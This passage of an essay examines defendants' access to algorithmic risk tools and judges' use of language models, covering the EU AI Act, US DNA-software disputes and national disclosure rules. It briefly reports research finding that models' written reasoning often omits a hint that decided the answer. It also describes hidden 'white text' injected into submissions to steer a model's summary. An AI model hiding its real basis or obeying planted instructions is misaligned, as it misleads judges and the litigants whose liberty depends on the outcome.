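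For a system that does qualify, the provider, usually the company that develops it, must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must check the data for biases. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give the court instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override the result.

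Most of this information never reaches the parties. The technical documentation goes to public authorities and, for some products, to independent certifiers. Certifiers have no role for court tools, so the provider assesses its own compliance. The court receives the instructions, but a defendant has no direct right to the instructions or the technical documentation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives an affected person the right to an explanation from the organization that used the system, presumably the court. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions that a human made with the help of an AI system's output.

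Article 86 is closer to the pragmatic reasons that Hendrickx proposes than to her technical ones. A judge could satisfy it by explaining how she used the score and why she reached her decision, without disclosing any weights or past cases. National law can also restrict the right if the restriction complies with EU law. The right would still have helped the Dutch families whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud, because officials would have had to tell them that software had flagged their claims.

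### Duties that apply now and duties that have to wait

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities in charge.

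The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules, the provider's duties on data, documentation and oversight, and the duties of the organizations that use the systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date. Under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, provisions without a special date have applied since August 2, 2026.

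The right to an explanation is formally already in force, but it applies only to decisions based on a "high-risk" system in Annex III, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A litigant could argue that the annex already names court tools and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. A court could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, so the right does not yet apply. The second reading seems slightly more natural, but the text is inconclusive.

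Tools already in use may have much longer to comply. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The European Union also clarified that if one unit of a model was on the market before the new date, the exemption covers every later copy of the same model. A court could therefore buy an unchanged tool in 2029 and not have to comply until August 2030. The exemption may also be broad enough to delay Article 86 for these tools.

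| Material | Who must provide it, and to whom | Legal basis | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own data | The organization that holds them, to the person | GDPR, Article 15(1) | Applies, but not to criminal proceedings |
| The logic of a solely automated decision | The same organization, to the person | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Applies, but not to criminal proceedings |
| Notice that a high-risk system was involved | The court or agency, to the person | AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2027 |
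| Instructions on accuracy and limits | The provider, to the court | AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 |
| Technical documentation | The provider, to the authorities | AI Act, Article 11 | From December 2027 |
| The system's role in a decision | The court or agency, to the person | AI Act, Article 86 | Formally in force, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 |

Until December 2027, the Act does not require a court to tell a person that it used an AI system, even though that person may already have a right to ask how the court used it.

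### Published assumptions in the Netherlands

In May 2017, the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions in a program called AERIUS, completely, in good time and on their own initiative. Officials had used the program to calculate how nitrogen emissions from livestock farms would affect protected nature areas, and environmental groups had challenged the farms' permits. The court was concerned that opponents of a permit would be at a disadvantage if part of the decision came out of a black box.

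In some ways, this right is stronger than any in the GDPR or the AI Act. It covers partly automated decisions, and because the material is public, any expert can check it before a dispute begins. It also covers the choices behind a program, so the county in the invented bail example would have had to publish its reasons for setting the cut-off at 45%.

The duty applies to administrative bodies, not to judges deciding cases. The government also controlled AERIUS, whereas a court that rents a tool from a company cannot publish information the company has not given it. To meet the Dutch standard, a court administration would have to write disclosure into the contract before buying the tool.

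### Source code in American criminal cases

In the United States, defendants have fought over disclosure mostly in cases about DNA software. One such program, TrueAllele, interprets DNA samples, including mixtures from several people, and its developer treats the source code as a trade secret. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined 24 proceedings involving disputes over access to this code. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

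In one of these cases, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court thought the defense already had enough information about the program. Patents and published articles described its method, the defense's own expert had shown that she understood it, and peer-reviewed studies had examined the program's reliability. But a description of a method does not show how programmers implemented it, and much of the evidence of reliability came from the developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

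In *State v. Pickett* (2021), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court granted the defense access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. The judges noted that Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies in the case. The defense could also cite New York City's DNA software, whose code had been released under the 2016 federal court order. Experts who examined that code found that the program ignored some of the less informative parts of the DNA. Nobody could have discovered this omission from the documentation, and it was later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

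Under *Pickett*, a defendant must show a particular need for a program's code before getting access to it. Pickett's lawyers managed this largely because another court had already ordered the disclosure of a similar program. Cen and colleagues call the general problem a "Catch-22" because a party must justify access with evidence that only access can provide.

*Pickett* also concerned scientific evidence for a trial, where the prosecution must show that a new method is reliable. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, as in *Loomis*, so a defendant with a risk score has a weaker claim to access. *Walls* supports a request to see his answers and how they were scored, but not the software.

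Representative Mark Takano introduced versions of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The bill would have prevented companies from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from criminal defendants, and required a federal agency to develop testing standards for forensic software. None of the versions became law, and the last lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill might not have helped someone like Loomis anyway, because it covered software that analyzes evidence.

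A 2019 Idaho law opens the records behind pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection and entitles defendants to see all the calculations and data behind their own scores. It also bars developers from claiming trade secrecy to block disclosure of those records in court. The law covers only pretrial tools, but it gives defendants nearly everything Loomis asked for.

### Outcomes in 168 disputes

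The DNA cases suggest that access matters, but they are few and unusual. In *Beyond Explanation*, the independent researcher Matthew Stewart (2026) collected 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions, from 19 countries and the years 2012 to 2025. They involve areas such as hiring, credit, housing, public benefits and criminal justice. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment for the challenger, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

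| Access to evidence | Successful | Unsuccessful | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Of the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with some access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without any. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, not a court victory. The six failures with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms, which American law largely protects from liability for what their users post.

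As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not show that access causes plaintiffs to win, and he describes his findings as diagnostic, not causal. Lawyers rarely file cases they cannot prove, and people who gain access and find nothing may drop their claims. A judge may order disclosure because a case is strong, and the plaintiff may then win on the merits for the same reason. Resources also matter. Government agencies and well-funded organizations brought 85 of the resolved cases and obtained evidence in all of them, so part of the difference may be due to who was suing.

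Stewart also coded every case alone. He recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same result on access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that another person would agree. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. Specific claims are more likely to succeed, so this rule alone could produce some of the pattern. He presents *Loomis* as an example of denied access, although Loomis had seen his scores and 21 of his answers. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent. The main one lists 8 unsuccessful cases with access and 10 without, while another lists 7 and 12.

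The second table compares explanations with evidence. Challengers with access won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organization had given a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. All four challengers with a detailed explanation but no access lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with Freiesleben and colleagues' argument that a faithful explanation often contains nothing that shows a decision to be wrong.

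Stewart's main argument is that a legal system should reject a challenge because the evidence does not support it, not because the challenger could not obtain evidence. This seems right, and it does not depend on these numbers. It would still be right if most people who gained access went on to lose.

### A right to try other inputs

Stewart proposes that anyone who suffers an adverse decision should be able to test the system with altered inputs, which he calls *counterfactual interrogation*. The person would have 30 days to request access to a separate copy of the system. They could enter up to 50 variations and see the score for each, but not the formula or the training data. The copy would have to be the version that made the decision. If the organization had not kept that version, the law would presume that the missing evidence counted against the organization.

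His example is Maria, a 58-year-old whom a hiring program rejects because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. She now has evidence that the program penalizes age. The employer has to justify the difference, though the result does not automatically reverse the decision.

Stewart's proposal lets the affected person choose what to change in the data, whereas the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case leaves that choice to the company. The 23-year-old with the bail score could enter an age of 30 and see his estimate fall from 50% to 31%.

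Stewart lists several results that would justify an appeal, such as a variation that moves the score across the cut-off or changes a person's rank by more than 15 percentile points. These rules would need adapting for courts. A bail score should fall when a lawyer removes two arrests from the input, so a lower score does not by itself show a fault. She would also have to argue that the original entry was false or that the fact she changed should not count. The test also cannot show whether the scores predict behavior well, so she would still need validation data.

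The right would apply even when a human made the final decision and the score was only advice. An organization might reply that its staff would have decided the same way without the score. Stewart answers that if the score influenced them, its sensitivity needs explaining, and if it did not, one may ask why the organization uses it. The second point is less convincing for judges, who may reasonably read a score and find that it adds nothing in a particular case. But the argument still gives some reason to question assurances like Judge Horne's.

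### Objections to disclosure

Vendors object that competitors could copy their product if its design became public. This concern is reasonable for source code, but a protective order addresses most of it by limiting disclosure to the defense's lawyers and an expert who does not work for a competitor. If that still seems too risky, the court can limit the expert to closed inspection on an offline computer, as in some patent cases. This protects the vendor well but can make the expert's work slow and expensive, so a judge who orders it should ensure that the expert has enough time and can take usable notes.

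Query access can reveal the formula of a simple model even if nobody is shown it. Stewart argues that a limit of 50 queries would prevent people from mapping the system, which may be true of complex models. But if the COMPAS scale for general recidivism is a linear equation with 25 items, as Northpointe describes it, an expert who could enter any answers and see the raw scores would need only 26 runs to work out every weight, one as a baseline and one for each item. A court could reduce this risk by having the system return only the decile, or by putting the results under a protective order. It could also conclude that 25 weights don't deserve much protection when someone's liberty depends on them.

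Other people's privacy is a stronger objection where the material consists of past cases. Criminal records and interview answers are sensitive, and removing names may not conceal the identity of someone with an unusual history. The expert in CK's case wanted to give her a list of scores that could have contained other people's data. The Court of Justice would have such material go to the court or authority first. A court can also appoint its own expert to analyze the records and report only totals. Many challenges do not require other people's records, since a wrong entry concerns only the defendant and the local reoffending rate is a single figure that identifies nobody.

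The worry that people will game a tool if they know how it works is more serious for questionnaires, because a person who knows which answers raise his score may lie. There is little to game in a tool like the PSA, whose points are already public, because a defendant cannot change his age or past arrests. The risk of lying is a reason to prefer facts that staff can verify, but a fairly weak reason to keep the scoring secret after someone has answered.

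Stewart points out that companies can also cheat on these tests. A vendor could program the test copy to ignore age or postcode while the real system kept using them, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. He suggests unannounced audits and penalties for vendors whose systems behave differently when tested. A court could use a simpler safeguard by first entering the defendant's original facts and checking that the copy gives the original score. This would catch an outdated copy, but not one carefully designed to cheat.

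Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Under a protective order, a defendant can inspect the code but still needs money to hire someone who can read it. Cen and colleagues list expertise, computing power and infrastructure among the resources that companies have and their opponents lack. A court-appointed expert spares the defendant the expense, and the Vienna court used one in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. But judges may defer to their own expert as readily as to the tool, so both sides should be able to question the expert and see the answers.

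Organizations also argue that access is irrelevant because a person made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a case about visa applications, the Canadian government described its Chinook software as just an interface that displays information to immigration officers. Cen and colleagues reply that the display can influence officers, since it includes a risk score from another program. Chinook also let officers choose from ready-made reasons for refusing a visa. A court that uses a similar system could issue written reasons for every decision even if no one had worked out the reasons for that particular case.

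Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. If a company will not reveal its model, a party may learn as much from unlimited queries, enough computing power and the system's logs. This approach is sensible for risk scores. At a routine bail hearing, the defense could have the entries, the list of factors, a rerun with any corrected facts and a published table of local results, none of which requires the source code. A judge could order disclosure of the code when there is a specific reason to doubt the software, such as a rerun that fails to reproduce the original score. She should not expect the defense to prove beforehand that the code contains an error, because usually only someone who has read the code could know that.

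## Language models in court and the rules on disclosing their use

A defense lawyer can check a risk score against its inputs, because the tool uses a fixed set of facts and always returns the same score for the same facts. A language model accepts any text and returns text that may differ if somebody repeats the question. It can also give reasons, which a risk score does not.

Many judges already use these and other AI tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an article on when to rely on legal AI, cites a random-sample survey of US federal judges. Of the 112 who responded, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% had used one for legal research. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, asked member states similar questions in October 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence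 for Courts* (2025) report that 46% of the 33 respondents confirmed that their courts used generative AI, most often to summarize documents or help with editing. None mentioned using it to produce numerical estimates of case outcomes. HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, lists case summaries among the uses it is exploring.

### Reasons that come with the answer

Suppose a judge gives a language model the file of a man who wants bail and asks what to do. The model may recommend detention and add three paragraphs about his missed hearings. If she asks for a draft that releases him, she will probably get three equally fluent paragraphs about his job and his family. The quality of the first draft is therefore very weak evidence that detention is right.

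A language model produces the reasons for a recommendation in the same way as the recommendation itself. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, explains that a chatbot's answer is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which may not be the most accurate answer. This process does not guarantee that the reasons describe what led to the recommendation.

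Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models gave different reasons for an answer they would probably not have chosen without the hint.

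In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Models sometimes answered yes to both and argued coherently each time. The rate was 13% for the worst model but well under 1% for several of the best. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and quiz questions are very different from bail hearings, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold in court.

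A judge can easily give a model a hint by accident. If she mentions that the prosecution considers the defendant dangerous before she asks for a draft, the draft might recommend detention but cite only his missed hearings. A party can also plant a hint deliberately. The English guidance warns judges about "white text", which is invisible to a human reader but not to the computer. A sentence hidden this way in a submission could instruct the model to treat a witness as reliable, and the resulting summary might look ordinary.

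One can object that none of this matters if the reasons are good. Courts already accept sound reasons that a judge thought of after deciding the case, and could treat a model's draft the same way. Sir Colin Birss, an English judge who used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, defended himself on roughly these grounds. He took full responsibility for the text, and Legal Cheek quotes him as saying that he already knew the answer and could recognize an acceptable one.

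This is a good defense for a judge who has already worked out the answer, but a weaker one for a judge who has not, because checking a draft reveals false statements more readily than omissions. For example, a draft's account of missed hearings may be entirely true but leave out the hospital record that explains one of them. Language models also make it very easy to meet a formal duty to give reasons. If an appeal court asks only whether the judgment contains reasons, a model's draft will pass even if the judge barely thought about the case.

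### The records behind a summary

A language model's training data are almost useless to a judge in an individual case. They contain far more text than anyone could read, developers rarely publish them, and even a complete copy would not show why the model left one argument out of a summary. General facts about the data can still help. The English guidance warns that the models' statements about the law often rely heavily on American and historic material, so a judge has reason to doubt an answer about English law.

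A court can, however, keep the material specific to the case: the question or instructions somebody typed (the prompt), the documents the model received, the passages the software retrieved from them, the version of the model, and the text it returned.

In a hypothetical case, a 19-year-old has pleaded guilty to burglary. His lawyer files a submission arguing for a shorter sentence because the defendant is young, he has found a job, and an older man threatened to hurt his sister unless he took part. The threats are in phone messages attached to the submission. The judge asks the court's language model to summarize the file, and the summary includes his age and job but omits the threats. She sentences him to two years in prison, and in her reasons she discusses only his age and job.

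His lawyer will notice the gap because she knows what she argued, but she can't tell what caused it. Courts may sometimes reject an argument by implication, so the judge may have read the messages and found them unconvincing, or she may never have known about them. These records would help the lawyer find out:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Saved output | The summary did not mention the threats |
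| Documents supplied | Nobody uploaded the messages, or the software could not read the scans |
| Prompt | The judge asked only about the defendant's "personal circumstances" |
| Passages retrieved | The software searched the file and passed on the pages about his age and job, but not the page about the threats |
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Access log | The judge opened the summary but not the submission |

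The saved output matters most, because comparing it with the submission proves the omission. The other records help explain it. If the model received the page about the threats and still left them out, nobody may ever learn why, but the lawyer can still argue on appeal that the judge relied on an incomplete summary and failed to answer an argument that might have changed the sentence. The access log is weaker evidence, since the judge may have read the submission on paper.

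Rerunning the model cannot replace the saved output, because the same prompt can produce different summaries. Suppose the model omits the threats in 30% of its runs. A single rerun would include them 70% of the time, and the court might wrongly conclude that the original summary did too. Ten reruns would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance that all ten include the threats is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if the model omits them in only 5% of its runs, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The court would need 59 summaries in a row that include the threats to be 95% confident that the omission rate was below 5%.

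Repeated runs are more useful for testing the system before judges rely on it. A court could take old files, have lawyers list every argument in them, and count how many the model's summaries omit. The results would be equivalent to validation data for a risk score. The test could also show whether the model omits defense arguments more often than prosecution arguments, or whether the order of the documents affects the summaries.

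Developers can make some mistakes easier to spot. *CourtNav* (2026) describes a tool that searches long court documents, displays the passages it retrieves, and gives no answer if it finds nothing relevant. CEPEJ also wants systems to identify the source of each statement. A judge can check the summary against these sources, but they do not show her a page that the search missed, such as the one about the threats.

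The prompt is particularly important when a judge treats a model as a source of general knowledge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes *Ross*, an American appeal in which the judges disagreed about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. The majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries, and because both disclosed their use of ChatGPT, each could respond to the other. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which discusses using models to study what people consider reasonable, recommends that courts disclose the model, the prompt and any persona they gave it. The parties could then try to rebut the result with other prompts or models.

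*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) goes further and calls for a log of the AI's decision process, which the parties and appeal courts could examine much as they examine a judge's reasoning. A log of prompts, documents and outputs would serve this purpose well. The model's written reasoning would be a less reliable record, because the experiment with hints shows that such reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

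### Telling the parties

The lawyer in the burglary case cannot ask for any of these records unless she knows the judge used a summary. This is the best argument for disclosure, and CEPEJ accepts it. In its guidelines, CEPEJ asks courts to document clearly any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making and gives parties the right to know which parts of a decision the AI assisted. It also calls for all parties to have equal access to the outputs, so the lawyer could ask to see the summary.

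A judge could try to avoid this by arguing that she used the summary only to navigate the file, so it did not assist any element of the decision. The guidelines are also advisory, not binding, but they would give the lawyer a recognized standard to cite.

Under the guidelines, judges also need not specifically justify departing from an AI system's proposal. This avoids the bias in Kentucky's old bail rule, which required judges to give reasons for overriding a recommendation but not for following it. Judges must still give the ordinary reasons for their decisions.

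CEPEJ is less realistic about explanations. It wants systems to disclose their internal inference process and courts to use only interpretable models. Current language models have far too many weights for a person to follow, so this rule would stop courts from using them for the summaries and drafts that CEPEJ's own guidelines allow. Courts that want to use language models will probably have to rely on sources and saved records instead.

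UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, launched guidelines in December 2025. They contain 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. The 2024 draft asked individuals to provide meaningful information about when and how they used AI, and to let the people concerned challenge AI-supported decisions (Fortune, 2024). The final text also covers transparency and auditability and is a reference point for national rules, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. It therefore influences litigants' rights mainly through the rules that countries and courts base on it, and through proposals such as Hendrickx's list of pragmatic reasons.

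In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that judges who use a tool such as ChatGPT must disclose that they used it, what they used it for, and where the results appear, so that the parties can know and contest them. The case began in 2023, when a labor judge in Cartagena had to decide whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from fees for the child's treatment. The judge asked ChatGPT several legal questions and included the answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT.

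Like the decision in *Loomis*, this ruling depended on a finding that the machine output had not determined the result, which nobody can verify. The Colombian judgment at least contained the model's answers, so readers could compare them with the judge's other grounds.

### Responsibility without disclosure

Judges in England and Wales have no general duty to tell the parties that they have used AI. According to guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, they need not normally describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The guidance lists summarizing long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. Instead of generally requiring disclosure, it holds judges personally responsible for everything that appears in their name and requires them always to read the underlying documents.

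The senior judiciary kept to this approach in an October 2026 position statement accompanying the guidance, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) explains. Under the statement, AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output. Legal Cheek reports that a central steering group will oversee all pilots and new tools. Baroness Carr, the head of the judiciary, had described the aim more informally a few months earlier, saying that AI would do "the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

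There are reasonable arguments for this position. Judges have long relied on textbooks, colleagues and assistants without listing them in their judgments. The parties can contest the published reasons, and an appeal court can test them without knowing who wrote the first draft. If the judge has read the burglary submission herself, an incomplete summary does little harm. Compulsory disclosure could also lead parties to argue about software that made no difference to the case.

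But the system depends on the judge reading the documents, and a busy judge might skip that step once she has a summary. Even official proposals can encourage this. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired appeal judge who reviewed the criminal courts, suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements for case management decisions, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). A mistake usually matters less in these decisions because they concern how a case should proceed, not guilt. Still, relying on a summary is hard to reconcile with a rule that judges must always read the original.

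Full written reasons reduce the danger because the parties know the evidence and can see what the judge has left out. The burglar's lawyer could appeal on the ground that the judge had ignored the threats, even if she didn't know that a model had prepared a summary. A two-sentence bail ruling would give her much less basis for an appeal. English judges' case for not disclosing AI use is therefore strongest when they write detailed judgments and weakest when they give brief reasons in a busy court.

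Experts may soon face a stricter rule than judges. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that experts declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, and provide enough information for others to scrutinize it. Witnesses of fact would have to certify that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that the council's terms of reference did not include judges. A party needs much the same information to scrutinize a model's influence on a judgment as on an expert's report, though there is some reason to treat experts differently, since they supply evidence while judges give reasons that a higher court can review.

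### Bans on machine-written reasons

Some courts have tried to prevent the problem by keeping AI out of judges' reasoning. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, India, barred its district judges from using generative AI for decisions or legal reasoning. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this was the first such policy by an Indian court.

The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, followed in 2026. Its policy, which TaxGuru reproduces, forbids judges to let AI write a judgment, even if they review it afterwards. They also may not use AI to summarize testimony, or for any purpose in bail or sentencing decisions. Because the policy covers risk assessment tools as well as language models, a judge in Gujarat could not use a COMPAS score at sentencing as Judge Horne did. Breaking the rules counts as misconduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars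 AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal nevertheless denied that the aim was to prohibit AI. In LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026), she says the policy is meant to preserve public trust.

Quebec's courts adopted similar limits in 2026. Global News reports that judges there may not use generative AI to assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome or formulate the reasons for a decision. They may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in specified sources. They must check the results independently and cannot blame the tool for an error.

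The case for a ban is that writing reasons is part of deciding. A judge who tries to explain in her own words why the burglar should go to prison may find that her reasons do not support a two-year sentence. If she starts with a model's fluent draft, she may never notice this, particularly since automation bias can make her review less careful than she thinks. She can also ask a human assistant what he left out of a draft and why, whereas a model may give an invented answer to the same question.

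A ban has drawbacks in places with long backlogs, where a good draft of a routine order could free time for difficult cases. CEPEJ would not let AI replace the judge's reasoning either, but it considers proposed drafts acceptable in highly standardized procedures if a human makes the legal decisions and approves the text. It would limit generative AI to technical support where somebody's liberty is at stake.

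Help with wording is also hard to separate from help with reasoning. Gujarat's policy allows AI to improve the structure of a draft judgment and suggest an outline, as long as the legal analysis remains the judge's own. In the burglary case, an outline with headings for the defendant's age and job but not for the threats could draw the judge's attention away from the threats, even if the AI wrote none of the reasons. The policy also allows AI to support research on statutory interpretation and forbids its use in applying the law, but a judge who asks what a statute means may receive an answer that also settles the case.

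| Rules | Limits on AI | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Must not determine the outcome or displace the judge's reasoning | The judge reads the documents and verifies every output |
| CEPEJ | Must not replace the judge's decision, reasoning or assessment of evidence | Parties may know which elements AI assisted |
| Colombia, T-323 | Must not replace the judge's own reasoning | The judge discloses the use and where the results appear |
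| Quebec | Must not formulate reasons, assess evidence or determine the outcome | The judge independently verifies the results |
| Gujarat | Must not compose judgments, summarize testimony or influence bail and sentencing | A human checks permitted uses, and violations are misconduct |

Despite their different wording, these approaches all reserve the decision for a human judge. They disagree mainly about whether the parties should have to trust her to follow the rules. Courts need records even under a ban, because a paragraph written by a model looks like any other. A judge would not have to disclose every spelling correction, but she could disclose that a model had summarized evidence or arguments, or had contributed to the substance of her reasons. The court could keep the prompt, the documents and the output in case somebody challenged the decision.

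### Invented authorities

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and some of these have ended up in real judgments and orders. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision had cited cases that did not exist. The false citations suggested that the judge had used generative AI, though Global News describes this only as a possibility. The episode made the province's courts feel an urgent need for rules.

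In India, more is known about the source of the mistake. A trial court had cited fake AI-generated judgments, and on February 27, 2026 the Supreme Court warned that basing a decision on them would amount to misconduct, not merely an error in decision-making, according to Hindustan Times. In August a tax officer in Gujarat admitted that he had used AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. He was not a judge, but his admission established that he had used AI himself. A false citation alone does not show this, because a judge may have copied an invented case from a lawyer's submission.

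In cases like these, anyone with a legal database can detect the error by searching for the citation in the published reasons. Determining where the citation came from usually requires an admission or a saved record. Courts can catch many such errors before publication. CEPEJ recommends software that validates citations automatically and warns the user when it cannot verify something against an official database.

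A real case cited for a point it does not support is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the case. An automatic citation check would also find nothing wrong with the judgment in the burglary case. That judgment leaves out the threats to the defendant's sister, even if every authority it cites is genuine and every sentence about his age and job is correct.
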